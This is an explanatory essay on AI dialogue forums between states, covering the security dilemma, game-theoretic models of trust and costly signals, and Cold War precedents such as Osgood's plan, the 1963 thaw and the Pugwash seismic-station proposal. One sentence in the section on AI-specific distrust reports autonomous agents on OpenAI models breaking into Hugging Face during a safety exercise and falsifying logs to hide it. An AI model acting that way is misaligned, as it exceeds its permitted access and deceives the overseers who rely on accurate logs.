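# Multilateral AI dialogue forums and how they build trust between states

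## What AI dialogue forums are and why states distrust each other over AI

An AI dialogue forum is a recurring meeting where states, or people with access to them, exchange views on artificial intelligence without binding anyone to the result. The largest is open to every member of the United Nations, and the smallest are private meetings of a few Chinese and American specialists. Participants discuss the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), its military uses and the rules governments might adopt for it. Many of the governments involved also compete over the technology.

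States use a dialogue forum only to discuss AI, which sets it apart from treaty negotiations, regulators and standards bodies. In a treaty negotiation, delegates bargain over a text that will bind their states once they ratify it, as they did for the Council of Europe's convention on AI. A regulator has legal power over companies and can fine them. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, publishes technical specifications that firms adopt and that laws sometimes cite. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society groups, sorts international processes on digital policy into those with legally binding outcomes, those that set norms and those that only discuss. It places the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the last group. The co-chairs write a summary of each session, but states do not negotiate the wording, so the summary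 has less political weight. This also makes it easy for governments to attend, since they can hear a rival out without conceding anything.

### Kinds of talks and members

Diplomats classify talks by "track". Official talks (track 1) are between representatives of governments. The United States and China held a round on AI in September 2026, the first within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Unofficial talks (track 2) bring together experts or former officials who do not speak for their governments. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunication agency, ITU, describes them as a place for ideas that governments may be unable or unwilling to discuss in public. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, runs one such series with Tsinghua University in Beijing.

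In mixed talks (track 1.5), serving officials take part in a private capacity alongside outside experts. In practice, mixed talks are hard to distinguish from unofficial ones. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, by Founders Pledge, a philanthropic group that funds such meetings, describes an unspoken agreement that participants on both sides will brief their governments even when no official is present. The US–China talks on AI and biological risk fall into this grey area. The non-governmental organisation INHR runs them with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. One participant assumed that somebody at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the American side, and a former official in the same talks described debriefing old colleagues over a beer.

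Forums also differ in who has a say. An intergovernmental forum has only states as members with a say in decisions, and the official US–China talks are an example. A multistakeholder forum gives companies, researchers and civil society a formal part beside states. Global Partners Digital counts the UN Global Dialogue as multistakeholder but rates it only "partly open", because civil society groups still face barriers to taking part in a meaningful way. Governments disagree about which membership is right. In September 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, answering a question about whether the talks with Washington would suffice for global AI governance, said that the UN should be the main channel, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported. President Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist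 regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by the broadcaster Voice of America. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

Many private meetings follow a rule of non-attribution. Under the best-known version, from the London policy institute Chatham House, participants may use what they hear but may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation" of the speaker or of anyone else present. If a Chinese engineer tells such a meeting that her laboratory shelved a model after it misbehaved in testing, an American participant may report in Washington that a Chinese laboratory did this, but not who said so or where she works. Some organisers are stricter, such as the British conference centre Wilton Park, whose *Event format* protocol puts every session off the record and forbids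 quoting anyone without express permission. Such rules protect the speaker, but they also prevent analysts in the listener's government from judging how much an unnamed engineer was in a position to know.

The main forums include most of these types. The UN's scientific panel is only advisory, but it presents its findings at each session of the Global Dialogue.

| Forum | Founded | Who takes part | Kind of output |
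|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 2025 | All UN member states; companies, researchers and civil society by registration | Co-chairs' summaries, without binding force |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 2025 | 40 independent experts | Annual assessment reports |
| AI summits | 2023 | Invited governments, companies and civil society | Declarations; voluntary company pledges |
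| US–China official dialogue on AI | 2026, in its present form | The two governments | Private exchange; agreement to set up an incident channel |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | 2023 | Chinese and Western scientists | Joint public statements |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | 2019 | US and Chinese experts and former officials | Shared definitions of terms; published essays |

### The security dilemma

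Political scientists trace much of the distrust between armed states to the security dilemma, which Jervis (1978) described in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*: the measures a state takes to protect itself often make other states less secure. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy that large could also raid other states' coasts and cut off their trade, so it threatened them whatever Britain intended.

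Suppose there are two states, A and B, and neither wants to attack the other. A's government learns that advanced AI can find flaws in its military networks faster than its staff can repair them, so it funds a large programme to defend those networks. B's analysts see new data centres and a hiring drive but cannot see their purpose, and they know that a model able to find flaws for repair can also find flaws to exploit. B's government plans for the worse case, enlarging its own programme and cutting short some safety tests that would have delayed it by months. A's analysts see a rival speeding up, which seems to confirm A's original fear, and A accelerates in turn. Both states have spent heavily and run less-tested systems, and neither is safer, although neither ever had a hostile aim.

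Parts of this pattern appear between the United States and China. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reports that Washington limits chips because it does not want the Chinese military to benefit, which is a defensive reason on its face.

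Fear is only part of the explanation. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire said China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. The wish to be ahead creates a real conflict of interest that better information about the other side's intentions would not remove.

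Jervis used two games to work out when such states can cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. If AI development is like this game, each state would most like both to hold back, followed by racing alone, then both racing, and finally holding back while the other races. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each state would most like to race alone, and both holding back comes second. If the states play that game only once, racing is the rational choice whatever they believe about each other. If they repeat it indefinitely, it resembles the Stag Hunt, and those beliefs matter. Officials may also overlook the cooperative outcome. A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, compared the results if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, but did not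 mention that neither might build.

The Stag Hunt can put a number on trust, meaning a state's belief that another will keep cooperating even when it could gain by stopping. Suppose state A gives the four outcomes illustrative values of 4 (both hold back), 3 (only A races), 2 (both race) and 1 (only B races), and let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A does better to hold back only if *p* is above one half. If A believes that a state which fell behind would be at the winner's mercy, the worst outcome might be worth −6 instead of 1. The threshold then rises to 8/9, and A must be almost 90 per cent sure of B before it holds back. This illustrates Jervis's claim that fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can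 risk waiting to see what the other does.

Writers on AI tend to think that falling behind would be very dangerous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a United States whose AI systems would by default let it easily overpower its adversaries, and asks how it could convince them that it would not do so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that weaker states losing ground might be tempted to automate nuclear decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" launch system is a precedent. The American dispute over the hydrogen bomb depended on a similar judgement about the danger of falling behind. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought such a lead would be catastrophic.

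Which game the states are in depends largely on how dangerous they think an unrestrained race would be. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which state *i* maximises

*U*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ − *ψm*ⱼ

where *m* is AI capability and *ψ*, a positive number, measures how much the state minds its rival's capability. Safety work slows the growth of capability in this model, so each state cuts it to the minimum. The formula guarantees that result. It has no term for the harm that an unsafe system might do to its own country, and cutting safety therefore pays whatever the rival does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the claim conditional: if states perceive the risks as fairly low, each may have an incentive to race, even where coordination would have suited them better. Leaders who come to fear the systems themselves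 are closer to the Stag Hunt, and there a change in belief can change conduct.

### What AI adds to the distrust

Jervis argued that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive postures look different from offensive ones. AI makes that difference hard to see. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a trained model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy to another building. Founders Pledge points out that data centres may leave detectable traces, but outsiders cannot easily check what the software inside can do, and they may overestimate it. Promises about how AI will be used are no easier to check. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this, and satellites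 could not show whether an officer weighs a machine's recommendation or merely approves it.

Closer inspection is possible, but states have reason to fear it too. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), states that checked each other with current methods would have to be so open that they could compromise national security and speed the transfer of technology between competitors. The report proposes on-chip mechanisms that would check compliance without exposing other information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that verification methods have historically had to avoid leaking security secrets and, to a lesser extent, trade secrets. As of February 2026, *Demonstrating Restraint* still listed verifying claims about AI systems as an open technical problem.

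Civil and military programmes also draw on the same models. A system that a bank uses to find weaknesses in its own software can also find them in someone else's, so even an honest account of a programme's purpose gives other states little idea of what it could do next year. Rivals can also mistake defensive research for offensive work. After the United States renounced biological weapons and signed the convention against them, Soviet officials reportedly believed the continuing defensive work at Fort Detrick, an American army laboratory, was cover for an offensive programme, and the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Founders Pledge relies on testimony from Soviet defectors for this account, which is weak evidence of why a government acted.

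Safety research raises the same suspicion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like those rated highly. This may make the model safer, and it also makes it more useful. A rival may therefore see a government's large AI safety programme as an effort to build better AI, and scientists who share a safety method may give away an advantage. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* instead models safety work as only slowing a state down. Probably some kinds of safety work slow a state down and others improve its AI. States then have a motive to neglect the kind that slows them down and to distrust a rival's interest in the other kind.

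Finally, private companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI, so governments cannot vouch for what those companies have not told them. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could warn each other about them. In 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If they had broken into a hospital in Shanghai, Chinese officials would have had to decide whether an American company had lost control of a test or the American government had ordered an attack.

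*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that verification could allow states to coordinate despite substantial distrust, but much of the verification for AI is still at the proposal stage. Until it is available, a state that considers holding back must rely heavily on what it believes about the other side, including its next government, since no leader can bind a successor. Talking can make a state trust the other side more or less. In the Stag Hunt, for example, a hunter who voices doubts about his companions gives them a reason to doubt him. People who organise and fund dialogues often say that meetings "build trust", but Founders Pledge complains that they seldom explain how.

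## How talks can change what one state believes about another

### What trust between states means

Scholars of international relations disagree about what trust is, and therefore about how a meeting could increase it. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Andrew Kydd (2000) asked when states can reassure each other through costly acts. He treats trust as one state's estimate of how likely another is to prefer returning cooperation to exploiting it, which is a belief about the other state's motives. If Britain expects French trawlers to respect a fishing limit only because patrol boats would otherwise seize them, Britain does not trust France in Kydd's sense.

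In *Trust in International Cooperation* (2012), Brian Rathbun argues that leaders differ in their general disposition to trust, and that those who assume most people are honest are more willing to join binding institutions than those who assume most would cheat if they could. This holds, in his account, even before they have much evidence about a particular partner. If he is right, the choice of delegates may matter more than the agenda, because suspicious people will discount most of what they hear.

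Wheeler, who wrote *The Security Dilemma* (2007) with Ken Booth, has come to see trust as a bond between individual leaders that forms when they meet face to face. Such a bond could make a summit worth more than years of expert meetings, but it may end when either leader leaves office.

In *Anatomy of Mistrust* (1997), Deborah Welch Larson looked for moments in the Cold War when American and Soviet leaders could both have gained from an agreement but suspicion kept them from it. It is hard to show that mistrust, rather than a real conflict of interest, prevented a deal, because nobody can rerun those negotiations with less suspicious leaders.

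Kydd's definition of trust is the most useful for judging dialogue forums because it lets analysts calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

### Words and acts as evidence

Take states A and B again, and simplify Kydd's model so that trustworthy states hold back and untrustworthy ones race. A's payoffs are those of the Stag Hunt example (4 if both hold back, 3 if only A races, 2 if both race), except that holding back alone is worth 0 instead of 1. With *p* as A's estimate of the probability that B is trustworthy, holding back pays when

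*p* ≥ (2 − 0) / [(4 − 3) + (2 − 0)] = 2/3

A loses 2 − 0 by holding back against a rival that races, and gains 4 − 3 by holding back with a partner that also holds back. If A starts at *p* = 0.5, it will race even if B is in fact trustworthy.

Now a delegate from B tells a private meeting that B has no wish to race. How much A should learn from this depends on how often each kind of state would say it. Suppose 90 per cent of trustworthy states would, and 75 per cent of untrustworthy ones, since the words cost nothing and a deceived rival is useful. By Bayes' rule, A's new estimate is

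(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.545

Suppose instead that B lets A's inspectors into a military data centre, and that 90 per cent of trustworthy states but only 30 per cent of untrustworthy ones would do that. A's estimate of the probability that B is trustworthy rises to 0.75, and A holds back. The inspection is a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile aims would be less willing to perform. If hostile states would open their data centres just as readily, A would learn nothing from the inspection, however much B gave up to allow it.

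| What A observes | Trustworthy states that would do it | Untrustworthy states that would do it | A's estimate, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One statement | 90% | 75% | 0.545 |
| Four independent statements | 90% each | 75% each | 0.675 |
| One costly act | 90% | 30% | 0.75 |

The percentages are invented, but they show what a long series of meetings might achieve. Four weak statements bring A just past the threshold, provided they are independent. If four delegates from B read out the same ministry brief, A has in effect heard one statement and should stay at 0.545. A dialogue therefore gives better evidence when its participants come from different laboratories, ministries and universities and might contradict each other than when they repeat the same official line every year.

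Delegates also reveal things at meetings that they did not plan to say. Founders Pledge gives the examples of who attends, who defers to whom, and whether the other delegates treat an eminent AI safety scientist with respect or ignore her. These clues are harder to stage than a statement. Analysts can then compare what they learn with other evidence, for instance by checking whether the trade in chips fits what a delegate said about the size of a project. A bare assurance is much weaker evidence. Chinese participants in a private dialogue on nuclear weapons told Americans that China would not resort to nuclear threats over Taiwan, according to a Reuters report that Founders Pledge cites. They would have had good reason to say this even if China was planning such threats.

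Some organisers rely on personal contact to change attitudes, citing research in social psychology. A 2006 meta-analysis found that people with more contact with another group tended to be less prejudiced against it, with an average correlation of −0.215. This correlation is modest, and researchers first developed contact theory in settings such as student housing. Founders Pledge does not rely on the theory, because prejudice may not be a major factor in disputes between states and it is unclear how a change in a few people's attitudes would spread to a whole country.

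A can also hold back without thinking any better of B. Suppose the two states agree on monitoring that would reveal a racing rival early enough for A to recover most of the lost ground. Holding back alone is then worth 1.5 to A instead of 0, and the threshold falls to

(2 − 1.5) / [(4 − 3) + (2 − 1.5)] = 1/3

A still puts the chance that B is trustworthy at 0.5, but that is now enough for A to exercise restraint because A can rely partly on checking instead of trust. A dialogue in which engineers work out how to monitor a data centre could therefore do more to encourage restraint than one devoted to assurances, even if the engineers' opinions of each other's governments don't change.

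Kydd's full model has two rounds, and states can choose how much to risk in the first. Trustworthy and untrustworthy states lose equally if the other side exploits them, but only untrustworthy states gain from exploiting. Kydd concludes that some first-round stake is always too tempting for an untrustworthy state to pass up and small enough for a trustworthy one to risk. Two trustworthy states could then always identify each other, however suspicious they were at the start. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, reject this.

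Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. The computer gave each player either trustworthy or untrustworthy payoffs and told both players the odds that the other was trustworthy. At the lowest first-round stakes, trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves, so a partner could learn little from cooperation. At the highest stakes they made nearly 85 per cent, but few players risked cooperating at all. Trustworthy pairs did best at middling stakes, as Kydd predicted. But when the odds of meeting a trustworthy partner were only one in three, even at those stakes they failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time.

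The result supports Kydd's account of how signals work and the realists' view of how often they fail. However, the players were undergraduates playing for a dollar, so their behavior is a poor guide to how a security council would act. They also could not talk to each other, so the experiment tested the effect of actions and does not directly show what conversation adds.

### Osgood's plan and the thaw of 1963

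If early cooperation has to be risky but not too risky, one side has to make the first move. Around 1960, Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed a plan for this called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. Each side in the Cold War was quick to copy the other's hostile moves. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), a report of one of his talks, records his view that this sensitivity also offered a way out, since a state that watches its rival so closely might copy friendly moves too.

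Under Osgood's plan, one state announces that it intends to reduce tension and then takes a step large enough for its rival to notice but too small to endanger its own security. It invites a response without specifying one, because a tense rival would probably think any specific demand excessive. If the rival does nothing, the first state keeps taking small steps until its change of policy is hard to deny. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. If the rival makes a hostile move, the first state answers firmly enough to avoid looking weak, but not so harshly that the process ends.

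President Kennedy came close to testing this idea in 1963. In June, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, he announced in a speech at American University that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as the Soviet Union did not test there. The Soviet authorities stopped jamming American radio so that their citizens could hear the speech, and *Pravda* and *Izvestia* printed it in full (Matthew Bunn, *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, 2023). According to an article in *Clinton St. Quarterly* (1987), Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days after the speech. The two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days of the speech and on a partial test ban about six weeks after it.

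Over the next months, both sides also announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons. They withdrew some 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops from the two Germanies (Bunn and Holloway 1998, *Arms Control without Treaties*). Neither side negotiated these cuts in detail or verified them, but officials consulted informally before each announcement.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni studied the sequence in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) and thought it had worked almost too well. As Clinton St. Quarterly summarises his account, the Soviet government began offering its own initiatives, and Washington had to respond or spoil the new mood. West Germany objected, an election year was approaching, and the exchange stalled in the autumn. Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* argues that Etzioni overlooked the steps that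 continued under President Johnson. Bunn and Holloway date the end of the thaw later, after Khrushchev's fall in October 1964 and the escalation of the Vietnam War from 1965. A thaw that ended after one of the leaders was gone fits Wheeler's account of trust, though the war could have ended it anyway.

It is less clear that Osgood's method produced the thaw. Kennedy attached conditions to his halt to testing, whereas Osgood wanted the first steps to be unconditional. Matthew Bunn writes that Kennedy drew on Osgood's ideas, but McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in later years that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. The missile crisis had also frightened both governments, which might have sought agreements whatever Kennedy said in June.

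Bunn and Holloway compared the 1963 steps with other unilateral Cold War measures and found that conditional offers ("we will stop if you will") drew a response most often. Statistical studies they cite found that GRIT did better than tit-for-tat, in which a state makes one friendly move and then copies whatever its rival does. A single gesture without an invitation seems to have been too little to overcome the other side's bureaucratic inertia. Uncertainty about the response also deterred governments from moving first. In most successful cases the two sides had talked before either acted, which suggests that private talks helped because the first mover learned roughly what it would get in return.

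Khrushchev's earlier troop cuts show how a large concession can fail as a signal. Between 1953 and 1961 he reduced the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men. The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda, forced on Moscow by economic conditions and aimed at dividing NATO. In the model's terms, American officials thought a hostile Soviet Union that was short of workers would have made the same cuts, so they learned little from them. Khrushchev's talk of burying capitalism made matters worse. But other Soviet concessions in the same period reduced American distrust enough to help bring about the Geneva summit and the treaty restoring Austrian independence in 1955, which Larson has studied.

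In December 1988 Gorbachev announced a much smaller cut, of 500,000 men, with large withdrawals from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. The Soviet Union would have needed the withdrawn forces to attack Western Europe, and an expansionist government would probably have kept them there. Bunn and Holloway give the cut a key role in ending the Cold War.

### The renunciation that Moscow did not believe

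The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. It destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). Moscow at first opposed a British proposal for a treaty banning such weapons, then changed its position in 1971. The two countries signed the treaty in 1972, just as the Soviet Union was beginning a massive expansion of its own programme (FAS, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*).

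The American step was generous by Osgood's standards, because it was public, unilateral and large. Yet Ken Alibek, a Soviet weapons scientist who later defected, recalled that his colleagues had "no doubt" that offensive work continued in America, even if Soviet intelligence could find no concrete evidence of it. Destroying a known stockpile proves little to someone who thinks like that, because a state that also had a hidden stockpile could do the same.

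In the model, an observer's conclusion depends heavily on his starting estimate. Suppose a Soviet analyst gave the renunciation only a 5 per cent chance of being honest. An act three times as likely from an honest state as from a dishonest one, like the data centre inspection, would raise his estimate to about 14 per cent. He would need two more such acts, each independent of the others, to get past 50 per cent.

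American intelligence may have made Soviet leaders more suspicious. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports a finding by the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas that American operatives spread false stories which convinced Soviet leaders that the United States was still secretly making biological weapons. The historians contend that this belief led Soviet officials, at a minimum, to increase production of an anthrax weapon. The stories thus undermined a reassurance that another part of the American government had given.

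Founders Pledge suggests that more exchange between experts could have shown the Soviet side that the remaining American work was defensive. A visit to the laboratories might have helped a little. However, the Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, and Russia continued it into the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. Fear of a secret American programme cannot fully explain that history, and some officials may have believed the trick because it justified what they already wanted to do.

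### Reassuring a rival about AI

*Demonstrating Restraint* applies this way of thinking to a possible American lead in AI. It warns that a rival who expects the United States to gain overwhelming power might go to war first to prevent it. It argues that official and unofficial diplomacy can reduce that fear in several ways. Repeated contact gives some evidence of American priorities, though the evidence is noisy. Talks can draw attention to uses of AI that benefit both sides, such as work against disease. They give states channels for negotiating and monitoring commitments that require greater sacrifice. They also let American officials find out whether the rival believes their assurances or is considering an attack.

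According to the paper, talks would not be enough. Private assurances are what game theorists call cheap talk. A state loses nothing by giving them, so an aggressive state would give them too. A rival also has to judge how the United States would behave with far more power than it has now, and US conduct while other states can still restrain it may be a poor guide. Governments also change. Suppose state A puts the chance that state B is trustworthy at 0.75, but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a trustworthy B will have turned aggressive by the time it matters. A's estimate that B will be trustworthy at that point is then 0.6, below the threshold of 2/3. Regular talks help by keeping A's information up to date, but A cannot hold talks with a future government.

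Even expensive gestures can fail to signal good faith in this setting. Let *V* be what an aggressive state would gain by using an overwhelming advantage against its rival, and let *m* be the cost of a gesture it makes beforehand, such as money spent on a shared project. Using the advantage is then worth *V* − *m* and refraining is worth −*m*, so the cost of the gesture does not affect the choice. An aggressive state would pay *m* to prevent an early war and exploit its lead later. Yoder and Haynes's players could signal good faith because an untrustworthy player who cooperated gave up an immediate gain, whereas a state waiting for a decisive lead gives up very little by cooperating.

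With a public pledge, by contrast, a state loses *m* only if it breaks its word. Refraining is then worth 0 and breaking the pledge is worth *V* − *m*, so the pledge restrains an aggressive state only if *m* is at least *V*. According to the paper, damage to a country's reputation would probably not be large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other states might no longer be able to.

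The paper therefore discusses commitments that would be harder to escape. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in another jurisdiction and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The paper calls such measures speculative and US acceptance of them today very unlikely. Some milder signals could even cause alarm. For example, new rules on AI-derived weapons might lead a rival to believe that such weapons were close.

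These conclusions apply to the hardest case, in which the rival is sure that America will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. Real governments are probably less certain of both, so a modest change in belief, which diplomacy could plausibly produce, may be enough to keep a rival from starting a war.

### Does trust come before cooperation?

A sceptic might reply that states cooperate when it suits them, and that trust comes afterwards, if at all. The Cold War offers some support for this view. The Soviet Union and the United States had already traded their missiles in Cuba and Turkey in a secret deal before Kennedy spoke of peace. Some organisers of AI dialogues likewise say that their talks rest on mutual interest, not trust. In the model, too, good monitoring produces restraint without changing A's opinion of B.

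Yoder and Haynes's experiment is a better test than history of whether trust comes before cooperation, because the experimenters set the level of trust themselves. Before anyone had cooperated, they randomly assigned the odds of meeting a trustworthy partner, and trustworthy players cooperated more often when those odds were higher. In that setting, at least, trust led to cooperation. Cooperation also increased trust, since players grew more confident in a partner who had cooperated in the first round, especially when the stakes had been high. A state with no trust at all may never take the first cooperative step that would let it learn about the other state.

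The sceptic's position also has a weakness, because cooperation that rests on interest alone may produce little trust. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* models a state that rewards every cooperative act by its rival and punishes every hostile one. This policy gives even a hostile rival a strong reason to behave well, so the state learns less about its rival's motives from good behaviour. A looser policy would reveal more, but the state would lose the cooperation of hostile rivals in the meantime. An AI agreement with strict monitoring and quick penalties would face the same trade-off. Each side could see that the other was complying, but would learn little about what the other would do if the monitoring stopped.

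## Unofficial talks between scientists in the Cold War

In Kydd's model, a state learns more from a rival's actions than from its words. The scientists who met at the Pugwash Conferences during the Cold War could only talk, since none of them had the power to close a test site or let inspectors into a missile base. Even so, two of the ideas they discussed reached Soviet leaders, and one became the basis of a treaty.

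### How the Pugwash Conferences worked

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death, on the dangers of nuclear war. Two years later 22 scientists met to discuss those dangers in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. They came from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Japan and elsewhere, according to *What is Pugwash?*, an introduction by ISYP, the Pugwash movement's branch for students and young people. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the meeting. Soviet and American scientists then had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear weapons with each other. More conferences followed every year or two, and people who met at them began holding smaller meetings in between.

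Organisers of the Pugwash conferences invited people by name, and the participants spoke for themselves. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, a profile on the Nobel Prize website, calls this a basic rule. The sessions were private. At the end, participants told journalists little more than which subjects they had discussed, according to Scientific Russia, a Russian science news site.

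Soviet scientists were nominally invited as individuals, but their government decided who could attend and monitored those who did. The Soviet group in 1957 included Alexander Topchiev, the secretary general of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and Vladimir Pavlichenko, an administrator from the Academy's presidium. At least one Soviet participant over the years was a KGB agent. Delegates who departed too openly from the official line risked losing their places, but Western scientists would have had little reason to take them seriously if they merely repeated it, especially as Moscow was also sponsoring peace conferences to promote its foreign policy.

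Participants had no formal way to report results to their governments. They went home and talked to people they knew, who on the Soviet side could be very senior. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group in the 1960s, was a vice-president of the Academy, and several of his colleagues had personal or institutional ties to the political leadership. Information also spread through personal contacts. Founders Pledge quotes the political scientist Matthew Evangelista as finding that Soviet moderates relied on foreign contacts even for basic figures on the balance of Soviet and American forces, because the Soviet military kept those figures secret.

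In a historical study of the Pugwash conferences, Kraft (2018) borrows a distinction between direct influence on a state's policy and indirect influence on the climate of opinion around it. She thinks Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may also have had direct influence. She partly bases this on the messages of support that heads of state sent to the conferences in the 1960s. These messages show that governments knew about Pugwash and thought it respectable, but not that the leaders had read any of its papers.

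The Dartmouth Conferences, which began at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1960, brought together a wider range of people than Pugwash. Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, organised them so that American and Soviet writers, academics and other public figures could discuss relations between their countries. Pugwash was multinational and mostly made up of scientists, so it was better placed to draft a technical proposal, but Cousins had access to both Kennedy and Khrushchev and became a go-between in a dispute over nuclear testing.

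### The sealed seismic stations

By 1962 the main obstacle to a complete ban on nuclear tests was underground explosions, which instruments could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government feared they would spy. At the tenth Pugwash conference, in London that September, three American and three Soviet scientists signed a statement outlining a large system of automatic recording stations. A Federation of American Scientists newsletter explained two months later that these would be sealed, unstaffed "black boxes". An international authority would receive the boxes from time to time, check them for tampering and analyse the records.

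The conference ended on 7 September. On 28 September Khrushchev (1962) raised the idea in a private letter to Kennedy, crediting it to two British scientists, Edward Bullard and William Penney. He wrote that his government did not share American doubts about detecting underground tests but was willing to help remove them. Kennedy's reply, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, called the suggestions interesting. However, his scientists wanted many more than the two or three stations Khrushchev had mentioned, and Kennedy still asked for "a modest number" of on-site inspections.

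An idea from an unofficial meeting had reached both leaders in three weeks. This was a quick start to what researchers call transfer, the passage of ideas or information from unofficial talks into government decisions. But the two leaders soon disagreed about what the scientists' signatures meant. In December Khrushchev described the boxes as a British proposal to which the United States had agreed. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that he had heard it was a Soviet proposal. He wrote that the Americans who signed had spoken only as individuals, and that none of them was a seismologist or had consulted responsible officials. Speaking as individuals had made it easier for the scientists to agree on a text, but it also allowed Washington to disown what they had signed.

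Khrushchev offered to accept three stations on Soviet territory, and in January 1963 he agreed to move two of them to suit the Americans. Negotiators then met ten times in New York and Washington. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Soviet side handed over a list of 73 permanent seismic stations, and both sides exchanged data on background noise at possible sites for the boxes. The Soviet delegation ended the talks on 31 January without an agreement.

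The boxes may not have been very useful. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, told the president that they would add "relatively little" to American detection and would make the system harder to run. He thought the United States could accept the Soviet figure of three stations or drop them altogether (Wiesner, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*). In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that left underground tests legal, so the boxes were not needed.

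### The misunderstanding over inspections

On-site inspections caused more trouble. The Soviet Union withdrew its earlier acceptance of them in November 1961, then in December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three a year. He believed this was roughly what the Americans wanted. He wrote that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, that Washington might accept two to four. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only a range of eight to ten.

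The original American figure was based on one inspection a year for every five tremors that instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists had claimed there were no more than 60 such tremors a year, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, and the United States would have asked for up to 20 inspections if there were 100. According to Dean, improved instruments had allowed him to go lower.

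| Date | American position (inspections a year) | Soviet position (inspections a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Before autumn 1962 | 12 to 20 | None, from November 1961 |
| November 1962, by Dean's account | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3, by invitation |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| By June 1963 | 7 | 3 |

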